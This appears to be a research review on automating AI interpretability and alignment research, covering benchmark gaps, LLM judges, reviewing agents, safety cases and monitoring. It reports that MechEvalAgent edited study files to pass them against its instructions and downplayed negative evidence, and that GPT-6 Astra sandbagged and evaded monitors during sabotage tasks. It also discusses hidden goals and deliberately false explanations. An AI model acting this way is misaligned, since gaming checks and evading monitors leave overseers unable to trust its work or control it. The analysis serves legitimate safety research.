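| Using the result | Direct | Sometimes repair or steer a model |

Current tests mostly cover the two empirical stages, so the gap is most relevant to empirical alignment research, such as the search for training methods that reduce known failures. However, general capability probably also predicts progress there. Cotton-Barratt expects the skills needed to automate empirical alignment research to overlap very heavily with those needed to automate AI capabilities research.

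Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. A new indicator would also be most valuable here, since Cotton-Barratt thinks automating conceptual research well would come close to solving alignment. But an agent has little chance to show conceptual skill when people give it the circuit, prompts and scoring method. A small gap on these tests would be very weak evidence of how well AI can do this type of research.

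Direct work is somewhere in between. An agent that can find an internal cause of bad behaviour might help repair a model, and WeightBench already tests simple repairs. But an agent can also audit training data or monitor a training run without looking inside the model.

### The case for the indicator

The best reason to expect a connection is that interpretability and alignment research require some of the same experimental skills. An agent studying why a training method reduces sycophancy has to form, test and revise hypotheses, much as HyVE does when studying a circuit.

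Agents also make similar mistakes in both. Claude Opus 5 misread its results on the Portuguese task, and Claude Opus 4.6 misread its results when a bug spoiled one of its SAE training experiments. An interpretability test that counts such mistakes might predict how often an agent will make them elsewhere.

Interpretability tests may measure a skill that the successful alignment projects didn't require. On *SAEScientist-Bench*, an agent has to judge its own evidence, whereas the automated alignment researchers could drop an idea that scored badly without understanding why it failed. The gap might therefore predict progress better in open-ended alignment research, where such scores are rare, than in the kind agents have already automated, although nobody has tested this.

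Interpretability tests also take less time to run. An investigation on *SAEScientist-Bench* lasts at most an hour, while a team of automated alignment researchers works for up to two days. *PACE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents in general, predicting their scores on resource-intensive tests from tests that need fewer resources and require some of the same abilities. But general capability scores take even less effort to obtain, because other organisations have usually published them.

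### The case against it

AI agents can do useful alignment research before the interpretability gap is small. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 found methods that reduced ten alignment failures in small models, although the same model reached only 73% of Expert's overall score and 46% of its steering score on *SAEScientist-Bench*. Anyone waiting for a small gap as an early warning would have missed this progress. The gap could still correlate with progress, because models with smaller gaps might have done the same work better.

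The gap also depends on the interpretability test. Gemini, for example, had the highest task accuracy on the synthetic circuits that Khan and colleagues used but gave the worst explanations of a circuit in an ordinary model. If two tests give opposite predictions of how good a model will be at alignment research, researchers need to know which to trust before they can use either.

None of these tests measures how well a model chooses what to investigate, but people have measured a small part of that skill elsewhere. gentic.news reports figures from Anthropic on how often a model chose a better next step in a research session than the human researcher did. The best model did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project that somebody else started is much easier than choosing the project. Still, a test like this might predict conceptual research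 better than a circuit benchmark.

### Rival indicators

A single benchmark may not predict progress in alignment research better than a measure of general capability does. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a set of notes on a paper about combining benchmarks, chrisg777 reports that individual benchmarks usually predicted METR's time horizons less well than a combined index did. Some did better, but they shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so this was probably noise.

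Anthropic has proposed a more direct measure of how much research AI does, called the R&D Automation Index. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the index, which rates the company's AI research and development work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and found no area of work at AL5.

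This index has the advantage of measuring real research. But it measures the amount of work AI does without assessing its quality, and it could rise partly because staff become more willing to delegate. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky.

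The index also covers AI research in general, most of which isn't about safety. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of its computing power for AI-driven research and development. If the AI-driven part is a subset of the total, computing for safety was about twice as likely to be AI-driven as computing for research overall. This is an interesting sign for alignment, but it comes from a single week, and Business Today notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computing power. An index of alignment research alone, with outside reviewers checking a sample of the ratings, would be a stronger alternative to the interpretability gap for predicting alignment progress.

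Other indicators measure whether AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence must come from inside AI companies. METR has since examined such evidence, and thezvi quotes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

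Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. People with access to the evidence can also disagree about what it means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

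Staff surveys are easier to collect but less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled a person's output. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of a similar survey, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers.

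OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes another measure of general progress: how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. But thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the measure covers only pretraining, and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different tokenisers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although GPT-5.2 is far better at research tasks, so perplexity would be a poor substitute for a general capability index when predicting progress in alignment research.

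### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether the gap predicts progress in alignment research by giving the same models a set of interpretability tests and several alignment tasks. Each model would use the same agent software and have the same budget. The interpretability tests should include finding and steering features, as well as finding circuits in ordinary models. These circuits should have been published after the tested models' training cutoffs. Human experts should attempt some of the same tasks under the same conditions, so that the comparison with the models is fair.

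The alignment tasks should cover all three of Cotton-Barratt's types.

| Type | Possible task | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Find a training method that reduces a known failure | Improvement on a hidden benchmark |
| Empirical | Train a strong model using a weak model's labels | Performance gap recovered, from one final submission |
| Conceptual | Turn a vague concern into a benchmark | Expert ratings, without knowing who wrote it |
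| Direct | Audit training data that contains planted flaws | Flaws found, with a penalty for false alarms |

For each task, the researchers would first predict the results from general capability alone, then see whether adding the interpretability scores improves the prediction:

A = β₀ + β_G G + β_I I + error

A positive β_I would mean that, among equally capable models, the ones with smaller gaps do better at alignment research. The Epoch Capabilities Index would be a reasonable choice for G. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) used the Artificial Analysis index for this purpose, but had to reconstruct some models' scores and advises caution in interpreting them.

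The main difficulty is finding enough models. To detect a partial correlation of 0.31 four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 80 models. With 20, they could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.6 or more. Adding older models would enlarge the sample, but Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so the researchers should check that the equation predicts results for models from companies that weren't used to fit it.

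Cost is another limit. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on one set of weak-to-strong experiments, so repeating that one task for 40 models would cost $720,000. The tasks would have to be smaller, which might favour models that are good at short projects.

The study would also need a control for errors in the capability index. Any index measures general capability imperfectly, so a second test can improve a prediction simply by measuring general capability again. To check for this, the researchers could replace the interpretability score with a score from an unrelated test, such as maths, and see whether it improves the prediction as much. A coding test would be a tougher comparison, since most of these alignment tasks involve programming. If the interpretability score didn't improve the prediction more than both of these scores, there would be little reason to use it as a special indicator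 for alignment.

Even if the gap predicts progress in alignment research, it could stop doing so once developers train models to close it. Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model on interpretability tasks and others on unrelated programming tasks, then comparing them on alignment research. If interpretability training improved only interpretability scores, the gap could close without corresponding progress in alignment. In a small example of poor transfer, Kabra and colleagues found that training a model to simulate networks made it worse at detecting backdoors in them.

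## When can people trust an AI's explanation of an AI?

People can trust an AI's explanation of another AI when the explanation has passed a test that a false one would probably have failed, and when they can check the result without relying on a model's report of it. Researchers can often run such a test on a claim about what one component does, but they have no comparable test for most claims about whether a whole model is safe.

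### How an explanation can mislead

The most ordinary problem is an honest mistake that reads well. HyVE described one attention head as favouring "x" tokens, which was clear and plausible, but the head attends equally to every token. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so good writing is weak evidence that its explanation is accurate. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, quotes the alignment researcher Seth Herd, who thinks models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". The article also describes users of Claude Opus 4.5 who found glaring problems in its work that it hadn't mentioned. When they asked about a problem directly, the model identified it immediately, so asking may catch some of these mistakes.

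Asking a different model to check an explanation may not help if it makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. The judges especially overrated models from their own company or family.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an effective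 number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With ten judges, n_eff is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. With a thousand judges and the same correlation, n_eff would still be less than 5.

Neither study used explanations of circuits. The correlation could be higher for those, because the agent and its judge may have memorised the same papers.

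An explanation can also be wrong because a system has optimised it to pass a check. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 explanations are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 26 explanations, and 18 of them (69%) are right. If the agent then learns to write wrong explanations that the judge accepts 40% of the time, the judge accepts 50 explanations, and 18 of them (36%) are right. The agent's score, measured by the number of accepted explanations, has nearly doubled, although no more of its explanations are right.

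Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a real example, with a reconstruction score replacing the judge. In an NLA, one language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. This needs no human labels and gives every explanation a score.

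However, a description can contain enough information to rebuild the activation and still include false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed important claims in explanations from a published NLA and found that the altered explanations could still pass the reconstruction test. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that ordinary NLA training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. A different training objective, which models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Optimisation doesn't have to make explanations less truthful, but when it does, people may not notice because the score is still rising.

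Finally, a model with a hidden goal might give a false explanation on purpose, and checks designed for honest mistakes might not catch it.

### Research that people can't reliably judge

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even without deliberate sabotage. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people assess the next. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy that agent.

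The argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp. Deciding whether a photo contains a bus is fuzzy, but people can still judge it well. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge. Training an agent on human approval of such work teaches it to repeat the errors people approve of, and the same people are then unlikely to notice those errors in review.

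Bowkis and colleagues think two tasks of this kind are particularly important. One is deciding what a measurement implies about alignment. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and white-box probes. Someone then has to judge how much evidence of alignment a good result provides. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

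The other is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a model is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the papers provide no evidence, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. The probability of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is 50 times higher. This can happen even if every paper reports its own results correctly.

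Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to find, partly because training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read. Their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

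In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment research can rely on this, because researchers may not discover that an assessment was overoptimistic until a dangerous model has been deployed.

People could reduce the risk of overconfidence by giving less weight to AI-written research, as they do with any source that has often been wrong. But this would lose much of the benefit of automation, since a thousand papers that nobody trusts may change fewer minds than ten that people have checked. They would also need to know roughly how unreliable the research is.

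The two remedies that Bowkis and colleagues consider most promising are both incomplete. The first is to train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. But an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns only about those tests, which may not measure honesty well. The second is scalable oversight, which helps people judge difficult work, for example by breaking it into smaller questions or having two AIs debate it. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, and existing methods provide no way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

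### Which interpretability tasks are hard to supervise?

Bowkis and colleagues don't classify interpretability tasks, but their definition suggests a rough division.

| Task | How people can settle it | Hard to supervise? |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing this head lower the model's score? | Run the experiment | No |
| Does this label fit the texts that activate a feature? | Read the texts | Usually not |
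| Does this explanation leave out anything important? | Test some combinations of components, but not all | Partly |
| Will a feature that detects lies in tests also detect them in deployment? | Judge how similar the two situations are | Yes |
| Do these results together show that the model is safe? | Judge how far the results depend on the same assumptions | Yes |

Most of what a safety assessment needs is in the lower rows, but current benchmarks mostly cover the upper rows. An agent could therefore become very good at the benchmarks without anyone learning how far to trust its conclusions about safety.

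Even the upper rows involve some judgement. To test whether a head matters, an agent has to choose the prompts, the replacement activations and the size of effect that counts.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks could score. They acknowledge that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### The circularity objection

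Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. This model can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Leike thinks the first step is much easier because alignment researchers can read and understand the work of a system at their own level.

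Leike concedes that current alignment work is in "easy mode" because people can still understand what models do, and that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending much of 2025 on them. But Leike thinks automated research may not need to wait for a solution. Researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. A model that lacks the judgement to choose good ideas could try a large number of them, filter the results, and replicate the most interesting ones many times.

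An obvious objection to automating alignment research is that it is circular. People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to make AI trustworthy, but they can't rely on the research unless the AI that did it is trustworthy. The circularity is especially direct in interpretability, because people who use one model to explain another may also want an explanation of the model doing the explaining, and a third model would have to write it.

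The best reply is that people can start with work they can check and extend their trust gradually. Joe Carlsmith develops this reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, using Leike's earlier term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same job. People can also evaluate its work without a complete theory of alignment, just as they can evaluate a colleague's work without a complete theory of human motivation.

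Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be the easiest kind to check, because experiments can show that a claim is wrong. AI could do a great deal of this research and use it to develop better ways of evaluating other alignment research. Researchers could also measure how well a model performs on problems harder than those it was trained on. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on medium ones, or train it on both and test it on hard ones that they can still mark. If the model does well at each level, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for them to mark.

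This reply answers the objection for research that people can check without the model's help. It is weaker for the fuzzy judgements in a safety assessment, because people may never find out that they were wrong. Carlsmith acknowledges part of this problem, noting that human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

The reply also requires the evidence for trusting an AI to come from somewhere other than that AI. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. The same story would be much weaker evidence if the suspect could easily invent one. Similarly, a detailed and consistent account of a circuit is better evidence of understanding when it comes from a person than when it comes from a language model.

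Leike's suggestion of repeated replication has a similar limit. If one model replicates a result ten times, it may make the same mistake each time. One reader replied to Leike's essay that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by one model, or several closely related ones, would lose this protection. Replications by different models and by people would be more convincing than the same number by one model.

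### Rerunning the research

The most direct attempt to check AI-written interpretability research is MechEvalAgent, the reviewing agent that Tan's group built. Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 studies. In ten, an AI agent replicated published work, including the IOI circuit, and in another ten, an agent investigated an open-ended question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. People wrote the other ten.

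An ordinary reviewer mostly reads the paper. MechEvalAgent also receives the research plan, the code and data, and a guide to the code, and it checks three things using lists of pass-or-fail questions:

- **Coherence:** Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Did the researcher follow the plan, justify the main choices and report any uncertainty? For AI-written studies, it also checks whether the agent did what it was asked.
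- **Reproducibility:** Does each block of code run, and does it compute what it is supposed to? A model in a new session then repeats the study from the plan and code, without seeing the report. Another agent compares the results, which should be within 5% of the originals.
- **Generalisability:** Does the finding hold in at least one example from a new model, and in one from new data? If the study proposes a method, does it work on a similar task? The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

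MechEvalAgent reviewed every study three times, and a study passed a question only if it passed in all three reviews. One of three human experts also reviewed each study using the same questions.

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one question on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. These figures overstate the problems, because a single coding error or repeated block of code is enough for a failure. On average, the agents' studies passed about 75% of the questions, only slightly fewer than the 79% for the human-written studies. But none of the agents' 20 studies adequately reported statistical uncertainty, whereas six of the ten human-written ones did.

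Some of the failures were serious. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, an agent claimed that the circuit it had identified was important, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components. In a study of acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset, as the instructions required, and got 0.72. The human reviewer hadn't noticed that the report misdescribed the experiment.

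The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 that the reviewers had not. It was also quicker, usually taking less than half an hour for an AI-written study and about an hour for a human-written one, while people averaged 2.2 hours per study. Its answers agreed with the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues let it read the documents but not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it gave too many studies failing marks. This is good evidence that a reviewer needs to run the code.

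The 20 failures that only people caught tended to involve interpretation. For example, an agent studying multilingual instructions reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across its task, but the figure came from translation alone.

It is less clear how many of the 51 additional failures were real. Bai and colleagues' human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each study. They rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but some of their disagreements with the agent were about what a question meant. For example, they agreed with it only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant. Counting every failure that appears in at least one of three reviews also gives a higher total than a majority vote would.

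MechEvalAgent had some of the faults it was checking for. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's files so that it could pass the study, although its instructions forbade this. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were ambiguous, and sometimes ran only selected functions when told to rerun the exact code. Bai and colleagues mostly solved these problems by restricting its access to files and tightening the instructions. *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier summary of the project, lists how to evaluate the evaluators as an open problem.

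### Ranking the checks

The available checks differ in how much they depend on another model's judgement. This ranking starts with the check that depends on it least.

| Check | Where a model's judgement can enter | What a false explanation could still get past |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism planted in advance | Comparing the explanation with the known answer | A test whose answer the explainer can guess |
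| A causal intervention | Choosing the experiment and interpreting the result | An experiment that has the same result under a rival explanation |
| A prediction on unseen inputs | Turning the explanation into a prediction | Inputs on which the wrong mechanism gives the right answer |
| An independent rerun | Deciding whether the results match and support the conclusion | A rerun that repeats a faulty method |
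| An LLM judge | The whole verdict | A judge that shares the error or prefers the style |

Grading an explanation of a planted mechanism takes almost no judgement if the answer is a single word, because a program can check it exactly. For example, researchers have trained language models, called Taboo models, to hint at a secret word but never say it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the activations of Taboo models with those of the original models and recovered the word in most cases.

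But a correct answer doesn't show that the explainer read the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection that an explainer may simply reconstruct the nearby text and work from that. If the text contains hints about the secret word, the explainer could guess the word as a person playing the game would. The test therefore needs a comparison with a system that sees only the text. A planted mechanism may also be easier to find than one that ordinary training produces.

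Causal interventions work on any model, and the model's behaviour determines the result. Their main weakness is that the agent usually chooses the experiment. It may choose an experiment that almost any explanation would pass, or skip the experiment, as Claude Code did in about half of Khan and colleagues' tasks. It would be safer for a person or a separate agent to propose the most plausible rival explanation and choose an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Removing random components for comparison is another simple safeguard, as the study of unanswerable questions showed.

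Predictions test whether an explanation is useful, which is slightly different from whether it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Chalnev in which written descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system that wrote the descriptions. A description can be distinctive enough to identify an activation without explaining well what the activation represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change, so the new inputs used to test it should differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

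An independent rerun is good at catching invented results and broken code. It is less useful for catching a bad interpretation, because an experiment that can't distinguish two explanations will give the same ambiguous result every time. The rerun in MechEvalAgent is only partly independent, since it uses the same model in a new session.

LLM judges come last because they can fail in all the ways the explainer can. They are still useful for sorting large numbers of explanations if people know how often they are wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose how to combine judges' votes, and planted mechanisms could supply such examples for interpretability. Researchers could take correct explanations, change one claim in each, and measure how many altered versions the judges accept. But the circuits in AgenticInterpBench are very small, so a low error rate on them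 would be weak evidence that the same judges could assess a circuit with hundreds of components.

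## What decisions could the gap inform?

The interpretability gap could help people decide how much interpretability work to give AI agents and how closely to check that work. It is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe. Measuring the gap is worthwhile only if the result could change what people do. For example, a company that would assign two experts to every audit regardless of an agent's score has no use for the score.

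The overall gap is rarely enough to make a decision, because it averages skills that matter for different purposes. A decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how often an agent that isn't ready would still pass the test.

### An invented readiness test

In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to let an agent trace circuits without an expert repeating its experiments. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is ready. It has a test that ready agents pass 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent is ready if it passes is

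P(ready | pass) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × u)

where u is the share of unready agents that also pass.

| Unready agents that pass | Chance of being ready after a pass | Chance of being ready after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 10% | 77% | 9% |

Suppose that giving a project to a ready agent saves 10 days of expert time, while giving it to an unready one adds 15 days of repairs. Delegating then saves time on average only if the agent is more than 60% likely to be ready. An agent that passes the easier test has only a 46% chance of being ready, so the company would keep its experts on the project whatever the result, and the test wouldn't help with this decision.

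With the harder test, a pass raises the chance to 77%, so the company would delegate. The average saving is 0.24 × 10 − 0.07 × 15 = 1.35 days of expert time per agent tested, so the test is worth running if it takes less time than that.

A useful test is one that unready agents fail, so helping more ready agents pass the easier test wouldn't be enough to make it useful. If every ready agent passed, but 40% of unready agents still did, a pass would raise the chance that an agent is ready to only 52%. Two independent passes on the original version would raise it to 63%. But if both tests used famous circuits, an agent could pass both from memory, and the second pass would add very little.

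A company can estimate u by testing systems it knows aren't ready. Haklay and colleagues did something like this with their one-shot baseline, which couldn't request experiments but scored about as well as their agent. Matching published explanations therefore seems to be the easier kind of test. An agent that receives shuffled results would be another useful comparison.

### From running experiments to checking them

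To decide whether to stop running experiments themselves, experts need to know whether the agent can design a test that might prove it wrong and interpret the result correctly. Routine work is less of an obstacle. Transformer reports that, given a description and some supervision, leading models can already write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results.

If the gap in designing and interpreting tests is narrow, experts can move to checking finished studies. If it is wide, they should choose the rival explanations and experiments and leave the rest to the agent. The gap was wide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran HyVE. Its code usually worked, but its test plans were often weak.

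Delegation can still save time when the gap is wide, as long as checking is quick. Suppose an expert needs h hours to do a study and r hours to review one, and a share s of the agent's attempts are good. The expert will spend an average of r/s hours on reviews to get one good study, so delegation saves time if s is greater than r/h. Bai and colleagues' reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per study. At that rate, delegating a study that would take the expert 20 hours saves time if more than 11% of the agent's attempts are good.

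That threshold is too generous, because it holds only if reviewers reject every bad study and the agent's attempts fail independently. Reviewers miss some bad studies, and an agent may repeat the same mistake on every attempt. Before experts stop running experiments, it would make sense to plant errors in some studies and measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Compute for interpretability agents

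For setting a compute budget, the current size of the gap matters less than how quickly extra compute shrinks it. The evidence on this is mixed. Agents that searched more on *SAEScientist-Bench* didn't reliably choose better features, but keeping the best of Grok 4.6's three attempts at each task would have raised its steering score by almost half. Extra compute may therefore help most when agents can spend it on causal tests.

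If the gap is narrow, it would make sense to run agents on many more models and behaviours, up to the limit of what people can check. If the gap is wide and extra attempts don't reduce it, more compute would mostly produce more bad explanations, and the money would be better spent on improving tools or tests. If the gap is wide but shrinks steadily with compute, it makes sense to spend more on compute, even if the agents' results look poor now.

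Interpretability agents also use compute that could go to other safety work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. A company could compare how many planted problems interpretability agents and this kind of monitoring each find with the same amount of compute.

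### Delegating audits

Audits are meant to find faults such as backdoors or hidden goals, so the relevant part of the gap is how many faults human experts would find but agents miss. An agent that describes a hundred harmless components correctly but overlooks the dangerous one could still have a high average score.

If agents miss few of the planted faults that experts find, a company could delegate routine audits to them and have people repeat a random sample. If they miss many, people should do the audits, though agents could still look for leads. According to Transformer, Anthropic has already built auditing agents that design evaluations, try to provoke bad behaviour and run open-ended investigations of new models, although these agents have many limitations.

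Random checks are better at finding an agent's recurring mistakes than at catching a mistake in one important decision. Suppose each audit has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake. If people repeat a random 20 of 200 audits, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 contains such a mistake, but any mistakes in the other 180 will go unchecked. An audit that could lead to the release of a dangerous model should therefore get a full human review even if the gap is narrow.

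Barez argues that people, including those who know nothing about neural networks, should stay in charge of the whole process. The main example is a doctor who asks an AI system why it suggested a diagnosis. An interpretability system reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the link doesn't hold, and asks for a correction. An agent finds the components responsible, compares several ways of editing them, chooses the edit with the fewest side effects and reports what changed.

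In this agenda, a good explanation is one that helps an expert notice a mistake. Barez warns that a system trained only to make accurate predictions might produce explanations that sound right but don't help experts catch errors. For audits, it may therefore be more useful to measure the gap by planting errors in a model and comparing how many errors experts catch with an agent's explanations and with explanations written by human interpretability researchers.

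Another of Barez's examples shows a weakness in relying on the expert. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The interpretability system reports that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, and it can steer the model's features to change its answers in similar cases. But shortness of breath after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which is much more dangerous than jet lag. A doctor who accepted the system's account and had the model steered to fit it could make the model worse.

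Barez wants corrections to be permanent, so this kind of mistake could affect many later patients. The planned checks for side effects would help only if they included the right cases. Keeping a person in charge is still sensible, but someone other than the requester should review a permanent edit. The agenda proposes a system that doesn't exist yet, so there is no evidence of how often experts would make such mistakes.

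### White-box evidence in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

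The guidelines cover training but not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups them into alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include tracking whether models recognise tests, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises a serious alarm. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

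To decide whether an AI-written explanation may count in a safety case, reviewers need to know how often such explanations are falsely reassuring and whether findings from tests hold in deployment. If the gap between agents and human experts on these measures is narrow, reviewers would be justified in treating an agent's explanation like a human expert's. The explanation might still not be good enough, because human explanations can be incomplete too. For example, the published IOI circuit leaves the MLP layers unexplained. If the gap is wide, reviewers should use an agent's explanation only as a list of things for people to check.

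White-box evidence that a model is dangerous is easier to accept than evidence that it is safe. If an agent finds a direction that makes a model deceive its users, people can confirm this by steering. But an agent that finds nothing may have missed the problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal. If the agent detects such goals half the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. With a 95% detection rate, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

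An agent with a wide gap can therefore still give people a reason to stop a training run, if they confirm its finding. Relying on a clean result should require a much better agent. Even then, the agent's detection rate would be measured on planted goals, which may be easier to find than real ones.

White-box evidence also doesn't have to include an explanation of a circuit. A safety case could include the claim that OpenAI's activation classifiers would detect an attempt to steal data, supported by the share of staged attempts they missed. The gap between agents and experts in circuit tracing would be irrelevant to that claim.

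### Why automate interpretability early?

The sequencing argument is that AI developers should automate interpretability while behavioural safeguards are still good enough to let people use research agents whose internal workings nobody fully understands. These safeguards include watching what a model does and reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Pfau and Irving noted that methods from this period could strengthen the safeguards on later models. If the behavioural safeguards fail before those methods are ready, people will have to rely on agents they can't monitor to build the tools for monitoring them. Fully automated interpretability research is forecast to arrive between 2027 and 2030.

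Chain-of-thought monitoring, a behavioural safeguard, may already be weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded that it was important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

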